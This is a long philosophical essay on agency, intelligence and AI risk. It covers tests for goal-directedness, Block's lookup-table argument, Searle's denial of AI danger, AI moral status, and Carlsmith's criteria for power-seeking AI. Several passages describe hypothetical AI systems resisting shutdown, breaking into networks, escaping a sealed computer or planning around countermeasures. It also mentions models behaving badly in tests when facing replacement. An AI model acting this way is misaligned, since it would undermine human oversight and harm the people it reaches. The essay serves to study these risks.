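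The score measures evidence of a goal, so it is lower for easier goals. MacDermott and colleagues ran a simulated agent on a grid with a cliff and widened its target from one square to three. The score of the best possible behaviour fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because many more ways of moving reach the larger target. But when they used a program to search for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed above 32. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so it behaved as if reaching those squares were its only goal.

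### A thermostat with crossed wires

Suppose a thermostat set to 20°C sends "on" to a heater when the room is too cold and "off" when it is too warm. An electrician then crosses two wires, so that "on" switches the heater off and "off" switches it on. The thermostat sends the same signals as before, but now they push the room away from 20°C. (Assume that changes in the weather still make the room too cold half the time and too warm half the time.)

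In a simplified version of Orseau's test that allows no mistakes, the thermostat could be following any of four rules: always on, always off, on when cold, or on when warm. Its goal could be to make the room as hot as possible, as cold as possible, close to 20°C or far from 20°C. Each goal requires exactly one of the rules, so the goals predict the signals no better than the rules do. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is therefore 50% before the electrician's visit and stays there afterwards. Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, and Orseau and colleagues put it on a "knife edge" because describing it by its goal is about as simple as describing it by its rule.

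If the observer leaves out "far from 20°C" as too strange a goal, the three remaining goals give the ordinary thermostat's behaviour a probability of 1/3, compared with 1/4 for the rules, so the probability that it is an agent rises to 57%. For the thermostat with crossed wires, that probability falls to zero. But a more generous observer could say that the second thermostat still wants 20°C and has a false belief about its wiring, which fits its signals as well as a strange goal does.

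MacDermott's score doesn't distinguish the two thermostats either. For the goal of 20°C, the ordinary thermostat and the one that always does the opposite of what would achieve it both score 1 bit per reading, the highest possible. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because perfect failure is as unlikely to be an accident as perfect success. They mention that one could give such a system a negative score.

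Crossing the thermostat's wires changes the effects of its signals, but the thermostat keeps sending the same ones. Under Kenton's test, this shows that it was never an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach this conclusion using the example of a heater that starts to cool the room. They add that designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

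A better thermostat might check whether the room warms up after it sends "on", and swap its signals if the room gets colder. It would recover from the electrician's visit within a few readings. It passes Kenton's test, and its probability under Orseau's test should rise, since a rule describing the checking and swapping is longer than "keep the room at 20°C". But if nobody touches the wires, its score under MacDermott's test is the same as the ordinary thermostat's. This is a serious weakness if we want to know whether a system would get around an attempt to stop it. MacDermott and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest that measuring behaviour under deliberate changes, as Kenton and colleagues do, might fix it.

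### Natural selection and viruses

Natural selection produces outcomes that would be very unlikely by chance. Very few arrangements of cells can see, yet eyes have evolved many times. Selection also responds when the effects of a trait change. After soot blackened the trees around Manchester in the nineteenth century, dark moths were harder for birds to spot, and by 1895 about 98% of the city's peppered moths were dark. The pale form recovered once the air was cleaner. If birds stopped eating moths, selection for camouflage would stop. So natural selection roughly passes Kenton's test, with reproduction as the goal.

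Yudkowsky calls natural selection an optimization process, but in several essays from 2007 he stressed how little it resembles a planner. It doesn't favor a harmful change because of a later benefit. If an improvement needs two mutations and the first is harmful alone, the first will usually die out before the second arrives, whereas an engineer who saw the benefit would make both changes together. Selection is also slow. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 100,000, and takes about 768 generations on average if it does. Selection also has no overall plan. It makes foxes better at catching rabbits and rabbits better at escaping from foxes, though it would be odd for a single designer to pursue both.

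People who treat selection as a planner therefore make bad predictions. In Yudkowsky's example, the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly bred from the groups of flour beetles with the smallest populations. The beetles evolved to eat one another's eggs and larvae, rather than to lay fewer eggs as one might expect. "Variants that leave more copies become more common" is as short as any statement of selection's goal and doesn't suggest foresight, so Orseau's test would probably classify selection as a device rather than an agent.

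*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) gives a stricter version of Kenton's definition, requiring an agent to be capable of representing how its actions relate to outcomes. This also excludes natural selection because, while an engineer can picture an eye before building it, nothing in natural selection represents an eye that doesn't exist yet.

A single virus particle resembles the ordinary thermostat. If the cells it infects change the shape of the molecule it attaches to, the particle doesn't adjust, so it fails Kenton's test. But its descendants may evolve to fit the new shape, so the lineage can adapt. A system with only one possible action always scores zero on MacDermott's measure, but the lambda virus, which infects bacteria, can either kill its host immediately or lie dormant. It lies dormant more often when several viruses infect the same cell. It could therefore score above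 zero for the goal of reproducing, even though the rule it follows never changes within its lifetime.

### Markets and corporations

By the third step of the mouse experiment, a betting market on an election isn't trying to influence the election, although its prices respond to news very quickly, which might look like adaptation. A candidate's price falls when voters turn against her, but it would fall just as fast if it had no effect on how anyone voted. The traders are trying to make money, and they pass the test individually. The headline phrase "the market wants a rate cut" usually means that many traders would profit from one.

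Kenton and colleagues use a firm as one of their first examples of an agent. Suppose a firm sells 100 lamps a week at $10 and would sell 120 at $8. Ignoring costs, it earns more at $10. If its customers became more sensitive to price and would buy 150 lamps at $8, cutting the price would raise its weekly revenue from $1,000 to $1,200. A firm that learned this would probably cut its price.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit treat a firm as more of an agent than a market, even though individual managers also adapt. They count a group as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it wants things to be, and the ability to act on both. They argue that a group's states can differ from its members' states.

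| | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Should we launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent, so a board that wants a consistent policy can't take a majority vote on every question. It could vote only on safety and profit and base the launch decision on those answers, but the company would then launch a product that two of its three directors think it shouldn't. Someone who wanted to predict the company would need to know its procedures as well as its directors' opinions. List and Pettit care about explanations that help people predict and intervene, even if a more basic explanation exists.

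This argument works best for organizations with procedures that keep their decisions consistent. A company in which every department sabotages the others may be easier to predict as many separate agents. Kenton's algorithm has a related problem, because it identifies a robot and a human as one agent when they share the same goal. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake, but List and Pettit might well think "one agent" was the right answer for a firm whose staff all worked wholeheartedly for its profits.

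### Where to draw the boundary

Many of these disagreements are about what to include in the system. A thermostat fails Kenton's test when considered alone but passes when its designers are included, and a virus particle fails although its lineage passes. Abel and colleagues argue that such dependence on choices is unavoidable. On the account of agency they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that judging any of these four conditions requires a prior choice, such as which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Kenton and colleagues agree that their results depend on which variables the observer includes. MacDermott and colleagues add that one can describe the same mouse with or without separate variables for how the world works, and that Kenton's algorithm finds an agent in only one of these descriptions.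 *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also holds that taking the intentional stance is optional, and that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of its arguments is that if a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding it, so a mouse wandering at random is as directed towards cheese as any other. This argument is weak because MacDermott's measure gives every such mouse a score of zero, which means no evidence of the goal. A better argument in the paper is that goals can be described in more or less detail, and watching an agent can't show which of them it has as long as one action serves them all. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just food, and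 a tennis player may want to win or to win quickly.

But a choice of frame need not be arbitrary. A train passenger's speed depends on whether it is measured from the platform or her seat, yet everyone can agree on when she will arrive. An observer with a practical question can choose the boundary that bears on it. For example, if whoever wrote the spreading, disk-erasing program is still releasing new versions, someone who wants to know whether repairing the flaw will stop it should count that person as part of the system. The program wouldn't adapt to the repair on its own, but with its author it probably would.

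Kenton and colleagues count the process of training a system by reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the trained system, because its rule for choosing actions no longer changes. This is less convincing for systems built on language models, which can take in new information without retraining. If a user tells a coding assistant that the "delete" command now emails files to a customer, a good assistant will stop using it to tidy up. An assistant that reliably responds like this across many such changes passes the test, even though its training is over.

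A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by comparing how well a model performs tasks, such as building towers from blocks, with how well it could perform them if it used its abilities fully. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than random. Suppose random choices produce a tower of 20 centimetres, a model's measuring and stacking skills would allow 60, and it builds 50. Its tower is 30 centimetres taller than the random one, out of a possible 40, so it scores 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

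This method tests how hard a system pursues a goal that the examiner has set, but finding an unknown goal is harder. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments on behaviour can identify an agent's goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions. The agent must see its whole environment and pursue its goal perfectly, even in new environments, and the observer must be free to design those environments. Real systems make mistakes and misunderstand their surroundings, so an observer may be unable to tell a system with the wrong goal from one pursuing the right goal badly.

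## Whether intelligence or danger requires a mind

A lookup table that held a good response to every possible situation would behave exactly like a system that worked its responses out, so no test based on behaviour alone could tell them apart. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that a table of conversations could in theory pass Turing's imitation game. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), used such a table to argue that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. In 2014 the philosopher John Searle argued that computers have no minds and that people therefore need not fear malicious ones. Someone can accept Block's conclusion and reject Searle's, because a system may need a mind to be intelligent without needing one to be dangerous.

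### Block's argument

Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not having more of it than someone else. He first improves the definition he wants to refute. Turing's game relies on a judge, and judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore drops the judge and defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. The word "capacity" lets the definition include people who are paralysed or choose to act stupid.

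His argument against this definition goes as follows.

1. If intelligence is this capacity, anything that has the capacity is intelligent.
2. The number of different conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite.
3. A big enough team with enough time could therefore write down every such conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. Block suggests giving the replies that his Aunt Bertha might have given.
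4. A simple machine could store the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats the search after each new remark.
5. The machine has a sensible reply to anything anyone types, so it has the capacity.
6. The machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".
7. So the capacity is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

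A critic is most likely to question the sixth step. Block supports it by arguing that the programmers did the thinking. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it and put it on the list. He compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. Jones is sure to get one point out of two, either from a win and a loss or from two draws, but this doesn't show that he is good at chess.

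Block argues that a machine with general methods of learning and problem-solving would have intelligence of its own, even if one objects that every machine owes its intelligence to its designers. Children, he points out, have their own intelligence although their parents raised them. He adds that a table that came into existence by accident would be no more intelligent than one that people wrote, because the machine would still only match and copy.

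Block can't say exactly what richer processing intelligence requires. He doesn't think he has to, because one can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better definition. He also doesn't require machines to think as people do, since Martians who behaved like us but processed information very differently could still be intelligent. He excludes only one kind of processing, so the argument is hard to dismiss as prejudice in favour of humans.

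### A table too big for the universe

If an interrogator could choose from only ten remarks at each turn, a table for three turns would need 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 replies. A table for 50 turns would need more than 10^50, about as many as there are atoms in the Earth. Block estimates that English has 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation has about 100 sentences. That makes 10^1,500 possible conversations, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

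Block answers that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it. He also suggests ways to shrink the table. The programmers could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, and store shared openings only once. They could also imitate a person who gets bored and stops listening, which requires fewer good replies. But he accepts that these tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

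Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) draws a different lesson from the table's size. People judge one another to be conscious after exchanging a limited amount of information, which Aaronson generously puts at 10^20 bits. A finite table could cover every exchange of that length, so anyone trying to show that computers can't pass Turing's test has to discuss how much memory or time they would need. If a program small enough to exist passes the test, the natural explanation is that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply to arguments like Block's extremely interesting but is reluctant to conclude that efficiency gives a program a mind.

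Block's conclusion about the concept survives the reply but matters much less in practice. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers can't store 10^1,500 conversations, so if it converses well on almost any subject, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations, though its size doesn't show what.

Dennett suggested building this point into the definition, making intelligence the capacity to give sensible replies without exponential growth in the resources needed. Block objects that this gives up the original view, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also finds the new definition ambiguous. A cleverly compressed table might qualify if a system only has to postpone the exponential growth for long enough, but human brains might not qualify if it has to avoid that growth altogether.

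Block's next example is a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in her body. It solves the same equations over and over, so the resources it uses needn't grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block thinks this computer isn't intelligent either, but admits his case is incomplete. The example is much weaker than the table because the simulation would contain a counterpart of every step in the person's reasoning, while the table contains only the results.

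### Cases that are not in the table

Tables also fail on cases they don't include. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, a multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12, though someone who has learned long multiplication can work it out.

Block's machine uses a table that covers every case that can arise in the first hour, but it has no responses for the second. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. A critic might answer that a person with unlimited memory and patience could carry on, while the table would still run out. Block concedes this because the critic is now comparing the mechanisms inside the person and the machine, which is what Block says one has to do.

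New cases are more useful as evidence about real systems. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) proposes starting from the assumption that a language model is a "Blockhead", the name philosophers now use for Block's machine, and looking for evidence against it. This is a reasonable starting point because neural networks can memorize the answers to millions of examples with random labels, where there is no rule to discover. A model may also have seen a test's questions during training. The paper concludes that language models can repeat long passages from their training data but can also combine patterns from it flexibly to produce something new.

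A simple case is addition on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Suppose a network trains on 100 of the 144 possible sums on a twelve-hour clock. If it memorizes the answers, it can only guess at the other 44, but a general method would give it all 144. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an experiment on this kind of arithmetic in which a network first memorized answers, then learned a general method, and finally discarded the memorized answers. A test that used only the training sums could have missed the change, because the network would have done well on them before and after.

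One experiment on arithmetic can't show that a chatbot works out all its answers. The same chatbot may recite a famous proof from memory and work out the answer to a question about someone's tax return, so whether it is like Block's table has to be settled for each kind of task.

### What the table does to the two definitions

Block extends his argument from conversation to behaviour in general. A robot's senses could register the world in small, discrete steps, as a digital camera does, without changing how the robot behaves. The number of possible sequences of sensations in a lifetime would then be finite, and a table could list a response to each.

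Under the effectiveness definition, a robot that followed such a table would be as intelligent as the person whose responses the table contained. Legg and Hutter's formula gives the same score to any two agents that always act alike. Someone who wants the definition for judging danger can accept this result, because a robot that ran on a table of a skilled burglar's responses would open the same safes as the burglar. The table would count as extremely unintelligent, as Block says it is, only under Muehlhauser's division by resources.

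The inference definition seems to support Block's view, but that depends on how one applies it. Suppose a weather station takes ten yes-or-no readings, and a table lists the chance of rain that an excellent forecaster would give for each of the 1,024 combinations. The table and the forecaster would get the same logarithmic score every day. If accuracy were all that mattered, the table would be as intelligent about rain as the forecaster.

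But if a system has to do its own inferring to be intelligent, the table doesn't qualify, like the robot with a built-in map, because the forecaster did all the inferring when she filled it in. A perfect record of forecasts then no longer proves intelligence, so an examiner also has to present new kinds of evidence or look at how the system works. For most real systems, new kinds of evidence are probably enough, since nobody can store answers to everything.

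### Searle's argument

Searle was already well known for his "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. In October 2014 he published "What Your Computer Can't Know" in the New York Review of Books. It was partly a review of *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines far more capable than people could escape human control and destroy humanity.

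Searle begins by distinguishing things that depend on observers from things that don't. A banknote is money only because people treat it as money, but it would weigh a gram whatever anyone thought. He holds that computation by a machine depends on observers, as money does. In a paper on an earlier version of the argument, Preston explains that computation is defined in terms of 0s and 1s, which Searle denies are physical features of anything.

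A simple circuit illustrates what he means. It has two inputs and one output, and the output is at high voltage only when both inputs are. If "high" means 1, the circuit computes "and", because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If "low" means 1, the same circuit computes "or", because the output is 1 when either input is. The circuit's physical behavior is the same in both cases, so whether it computes "and" or "or" depends on how someone interprets the voltages.

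According to Searle, consciousness doesn't depend on observers. A headache hurts whether or not anyone else interprets it as pain. So running a program can't by itself make a machine conscious, and without consciousness a machine has no real beliefs or desires. Superintelligent computers would have, "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle argues that a maliciously motivated machine would need real malice, which it can't have without consciousness. He concludes that there is no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up by themselves to kill us.

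Searle does accept that a conscious person could program robots to kill everyone they recognized as human. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine interprets him as saying that computers, like fire and nuclear reactions, are dangerous only when people misuse them. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) found Searle's criticism of Bostrom persuasive.

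The circuit example makes his claim about minds seem more certain than it is. Relabelling the voltages can turn "and" into "or", but it can't make the output independent of the inputs. How the output depends on the inputs is a physical fact, and thought might depend on facts of that kind. This dispute is unresolved, but people can judge whether an agent is dangerous without settling it.

### Harm without malice

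Searle argues that without consciousness there is no real malice, and that without real malice there is no danger of the kind Bostrom describes. Even if the first claim is right, the second doesn't follow. Suppose the output wire of the circuit opens the floodgates of a dam. When both inputs are high, the gates open and the village downstream floods, whether people call this "and", "or" or nothing.

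Searle sometimes claims only that computers won't *intentionally* set out to destroy us. Given what he means by "intentionally", that follows from his view of minds. But it doesn't contradict Bostrom, who never said that the machines would have intentions in that sense. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, makes this point in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. The reply quotes Bostrom's statement that his definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. Searle mentions neither this statement nor the footnote where Bostrom adds that whether such a machine has true intentionality seems irrelevant to the concerns of his book.

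MIRI also gives examples of harm without malice. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. An invasive species can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them, by being better at getting food. Searle denied that Deep Blue literally played chess against Kasparov, since it wasn't conscious of doing so. MIRI replies by imagining a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that could crush him. He would want to know which moves Deep Blue tends to make and how well it chooses them, and would hardly care whether it counted as a chess player.

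Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, writes that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger lies in what a system does. Searle had granted that behaviour is enough when a computer flies a plane or drives a car. Hibbard points out that such computers can already hurt people, which is why Google worked so hard to make its cars safe. In his view, computers that ran the whole world economy would be far more dangerous, whether or not they were conscious.

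David Chalmers, a philosopher who takes consciousness seriously, had reached a similar conclusion in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He set aside Searle's and Block's arguments, reasoning that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent. This is the right response to an argument about minds, but it doesn't show that anyone will build such systems or that their effects will be bad.

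### What a lack of real motives would change

Searle's point matters more for blame than for danger. Suppose a hospital's software prescribes ten times the right dose and a patient dies. The overdose is equally dangerous whether or not the software understands anything. But if the software has no understanding of right and wrong, it makes no sense to resent or punish it, and the responsibility falls on people such as its developers and the doctors who relied on it. His view is therefore a useful answer to a company that says "the AI decided".

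Deterrence can also work without a mind. People who fear prison are conscious of their fear, but a chess program will leave a pawn alone if taking it would mean losing a knight, because it can predict the loss and the loss lowers its score for the position. A threat to shut down a more capable system would likewise deter it only if it could foresee the shutdown and the shutdown would interfere with its goals. Many laws might meet neither condition. A system that doesn't care about money, freedom or its reputation can't be deterred by fines, jail or disgrace, which is a reason to worry more about it.

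Searle's point is most useful for prediction. If we know that a person hates someone, we can predict a good deal of what he will do. He may accept losses to hurt his enemy, and he won't stop just because the enemy gets out of his way. A system that used up a town's water to cool its computers, but lacked hatred, would have no reason to follow the inhabitants if they moved elsewhere, unless it needed something there too. Someone who expected malice would look for the wrong warning signs. MIRI agrees that human personality is a poor guide here.

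A more serious worry is that attributing goals to a machine may help us predict its behaviour only within familiar limits. We can predict Deep Blue's moves fairly well by assuming that it wants to win. A person who was desperate to win might also bribe the referee or stop his opponent from leaving, but nobody should expect this of Deep Blue, which considers only moves on the board. So if someone says that an AI system wants to win a contract and will therefore resist shutdown, we can fairly ask how they know that its "wanting" extends that far. It would help to change the system's circumstances and see whether it finds a new way to the same result, as in the experiments with the mouse and the cheese. Finding out whether the system is conscious wouldn't answer the question.

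### Moral status

Consciousness may matter a great deal for how people ought to treat a machine. Something has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. Kicking a dog, for example, wrongs the dog itself and not just its owner. MIRI compares machines to bears, whose behavior hikers can predict without knowing whether they are conscious. Learning that bears are conscious might not change the safety advice, but it would affect how people ought to treat them.

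Neither definition of intelligence entails consciousness, in the sense of having subjective experience. For all anyone knows, a system could score highly under both and have none. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth (2025) argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. If so, conventional computers might never be conscious, however intelligent they became under either definition.

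In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, "robustly agentic" or both. They consider robust agency as a second route to moral status, besides consciousness. A robust agent pursues goals based on something like beliefs, desires and intentions, and in more demanding forms can also reflect on and assess them. The argument from agency needs a moral premise, that robust agency is enough for moral status, and a factual one, that certain kinds of planning and reasoning are enough for robust agency and will exist in AI systems in the near future. Long, Sebo and colleagues don't claim that either premise is certain, but they think the chance is high enough for AI companies to start preparing.

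The factual premise is plausible partly because companies are trying to build systems that plan well. But robust agency has to mean more than behaving in ways that goals can explain. Block's robot, which runs on a table of responses, would pass any behavioural test for goals, yet it is hard to believe that anyone could wrong it. Treating the robot as an agent is enough for someone worried only about danger, but someone who thinks that agency gives a system a moral claim has to examine how the system produces its behaviour.

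Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, go further and argue that some existing systems may have wellbeing. They discuss language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a way of making plans. In a 2023 experiment, researchers put 25 such agents in a simulated town and gave one of them the aim of throwing a Valentine's Day party. It invited other characters, and some of them came. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that an aim like this can be a real desire because it plays the same part in producing behaviour as a human desire does. On one leading theory of wellbeing, a being is better off when it gets what it wants. The agent would then be better off if its guests arrived, even if it felt nothing.

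According to desire theories, something can be good or bad for a person even if she never feels it. Suppose a novelist moves abroad, the only copy of her book burns, and she never finds out. Many people would say this is bad for her. If a loss can be bad for someone without affecting her experience, the thought goes, perhaps a being without any experience can suffer a loss too.

But this step is weak, because the novelist is conscious, and that may be why her desires matter. Chalmers, in *Reality+* (2022), imagines beings who are conscious but never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion, and argues that it would still be wrong to kill them. This suggests that moral status doesn't require the ability to suffer. Chalmers nevertheless leans towards the view that a being without consciousness has no moral status, and the party-planner example doesn't seem to refute that.

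Another difficulty is that many things have desires of this kind. The firm that sells lamps has aims that help explain its prices. Closing the firm may harm its staff and owners, but few people think it also wrongs the firm itself. A defender could require more sophisticated desires than a firm's, but the firm's plans may well be more sophisticated than the party-planner's. *Can AI systems have free will?* holds that the usefulness of treating something as an agent is good evidence that it is one. If so, and if agency is enough for moral status, people may have obligations to a great many things.

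It is also unclear what would have the claim. Jonathan Birch (2025), in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto*, warns that a chatbot creates the illusion of one lasting companion, although different computers may process different parts of the conversation. If a chatbot says it wants the conversation to continue, the desire could belong to the model, to that one conversation, to a character the model is playing, or to nothing at all. Birch doesn't conclude from this that AI systems can't be conscious, and thinks any consciousness they had might be very unlike ours.

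Danger and moral status can therefore occur separately or together.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Has moral status | A bear | A newborn lamb |
| Has no moral status | A virus that infects people | A thermostat |

AI systems could in principle fall into any of the four groups. An unconscious program that designed pathogens for anyone who asked would belong with the virus, unless agency alone is enough for moral status. If simulated minds can be conscious, one that suffered on a sealed computer would belong with the lamb, and measuring its practical effects would not reveal its suffering.

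The hardest cases are systems that might belong with the bear. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?*, Long, Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) point out that researchers make AI systems safer by confining, deceiving, monitoring and altering them, which would raise serious moral questions if done to people. They find a moderately strong tension between the two aims and recommend looking for measures that serve both. One candidate is to keep a copy of a system after shutting it down. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic promised to preserve its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the models' possible welfare and the bad behavior of some models in tests when they faced replacement. A stored copy can't hurt anyone, and the company could run it again if it turned out to have had a claim to continue.

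## What makes an agent a threat

A harmless stored copy of an AI system still has all of the system's abilities, so being dangerous takes more than ability.

On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares consider danger from the victim's point of view, pointing out that a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand its chemistry. People also made fires long before they could explain combustion, and Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligent machines are likewise coming before anyone can say exactly what intelligence is.

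The lack of a definition doesn't protect anyone from a dangerous AI system, but anyone who wants to identify such systems before they do harm needs a definition. A fire inspector similarly has to say which buildings would burn before any of them does, so she needs to know what to look for, such as dry timber and bad wiring.

The comparison also leaves out that a fire, unlike an opponent, doesn't adapt to efforts to stop it. A crew that clears a strip of ground in a fire's path doesn't have to worry that the fire will wait until they go home. Sparks may carry the fire across, but they would have blown the same way if the crew had cleared a different strip. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a similar point about nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stay where it is. He also mentions that fires meet many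 proposed definitions of agency because they bring about one kind of outcome fairly reliably, but they fail Kenton's test because they don't adapt.

### The parts of a threat

A fire is a hazard. An agent is a threat when it has all of the following:

- **Capability.** It can cause serious harm if it gets the opportunity.
- **Aims or dispositions that could lead it to do so.** A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as obeying anyone who gives an order. The agent doesn't have to want the harm.
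- **Access.** It has the connections, permissions, tools or money that the harm requires.
- **Effectiveness against resistance.** It can succeed even though people try to stop it.

*Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), similarly distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do by default, and both from how often it can get round the safety measures in place. The chapter also passes on researcher Victoria Krakovna's advice to talk about capabilities instead of intelligence when discussing risk, because people define intelligence differently or associate it with consciousness. This avoids many pointless arguments, but someone who followed the advice too literally would consider only what a model can do.

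The last item is a comparison, so it can change while the agent stays the same. Imagine a system that keeps trying to get into a company's network. Each attempt succeeds with probability s. After each failure, the defenders notice with probability d and shut the system out for good. Its chance of getting in before that happens is

s ÷ (1 − (1 − s) × (1 − d)).

| | Defenders notice 5% of failures | Defenders notice 50% of failures |
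|---|---|---|
| 1% of attempts succeed | 17% | 2% |
| 3% of attempts succeed | 38% | 6% |

The more skilled system is less likely to get into the alert company than the less skilled system is to get into the careless one. But one company's good defences don't determine how dangerous a system is to everyone. Even the less skilled system would get into about twenty alert companies, on average, if it could try a thousand.

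### An intruder with a part missing

Suppose an AI system is very good at finding software flaws and using them to enter other people's networks. It tends to break into any network that holds something useful for its task, it has an internet connection, and most of the companies it encounters can't keep it out. This system is clearly a threat. Removing each of these conditions in turn leaves a different danger.

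Without its skill, the system would still try to break in, but would mostly fail. It could still do a lot of damage with access it already had. For example, a clumsy program with a hospital's administrator password could harm the hospital without having to break in. The system's developers might also restore the skill in the next update, without having noticed its tendency to attempt break-ins because it never led to anything.

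If the system kept its skill but never broke into computers on its own initiative, people could still misuse it. A system that carries out any user's request would greatly help a blackmailer, and the threat would then be the blackmailer and the system together. Even if it were trained to refuse such requests, it could still cause accidents. For example, a hospital might ask it to test the hospital's own network. The system might follow a connection into a supplier's network without detecting that it had left the hospital's, then crash the computer that schedules blood deliveries.

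On a sealed computer, the system could hurt nobody outside. That could change if a thief copied the system or an engineer left a cable plugged in. The system's skill at intrusion could also help it get out, an advantage that a program equally good at designing poisons would not have.

If strong defenders repaired every flaw before the system found it, the system would be an expense for them but still a danger to a small water company with no security staff. The balance between attackers and defenders could also shift, because defenders could run a copy of the system on their own software and find the flaws first.

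The program could also be dangerous without being an agent. If it only printed a list of unrepaired flaws, it would not be a threat in the sense used here, but a criminal could use the list to do harm. So checking AI systems only for harmful goals would miss much of the danger.

### Carlsmith's criteria

Carlsmith is concerned with a narrower but much larger danger, that AI systems will seek power over people and leave humanity unable to regain it. In 2021 he put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. He focuses on systems with three properties, which I paraphrase below.

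- Advanced capability means beating the best people at tasks that bring a great deal of power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Many smaller systems working together can count.
- Agentic planning means using a model of the world to choose actions that serve the system's objectives.
- Strategic awareness means that this model covers power. The system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

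Like Dennett, Carlsmith uses prediction to decide what counts as planning. The system must do something close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans, whatever happens inside it. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, qualifies, but thermostats and forest fires don't. A language model that writes an excellent business plan because someone asked for one doesn't qualify either, unless it writes the plan to promote an objective of its own.

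A system can have one of these properties without the others. AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only a Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. A chatbot can probably give sensible answers to questions about computing power and being switched off, because people have written a lot about both, but Carlsmith also requires a system to use what it knows when it makes plans. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds a related precondition, situational awareness. Some systems would have to know that they are AI systems, and whether they are still in training or in use.

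The smallpox virus had none of the three properties, yet it killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. Carlsmith could reply that the criteria are meant for a different danger. In his view, systems that don't seek power can do a lot of harm, but only as much as the power they already have allows, and they won't try to keep that power when people intervene. Viruses fit this description badly because they spread, which raises the limit on the harm they can do. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than contamination is, though they lack the relevant agency and intelligence.

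The history of smallpox suggests how planning could make a threat more dangerous. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against the disease in 1967 and declared it eradicated in 1980. The virus couldn't prepare for vaccinations in places the campaign hadn't reached yet, but an agent able to plan, had it learned of the campaign in 1967, would have had years to do so. Planning and strategic awareness therefore matter most for a danger that anticipates how people will respond to it.

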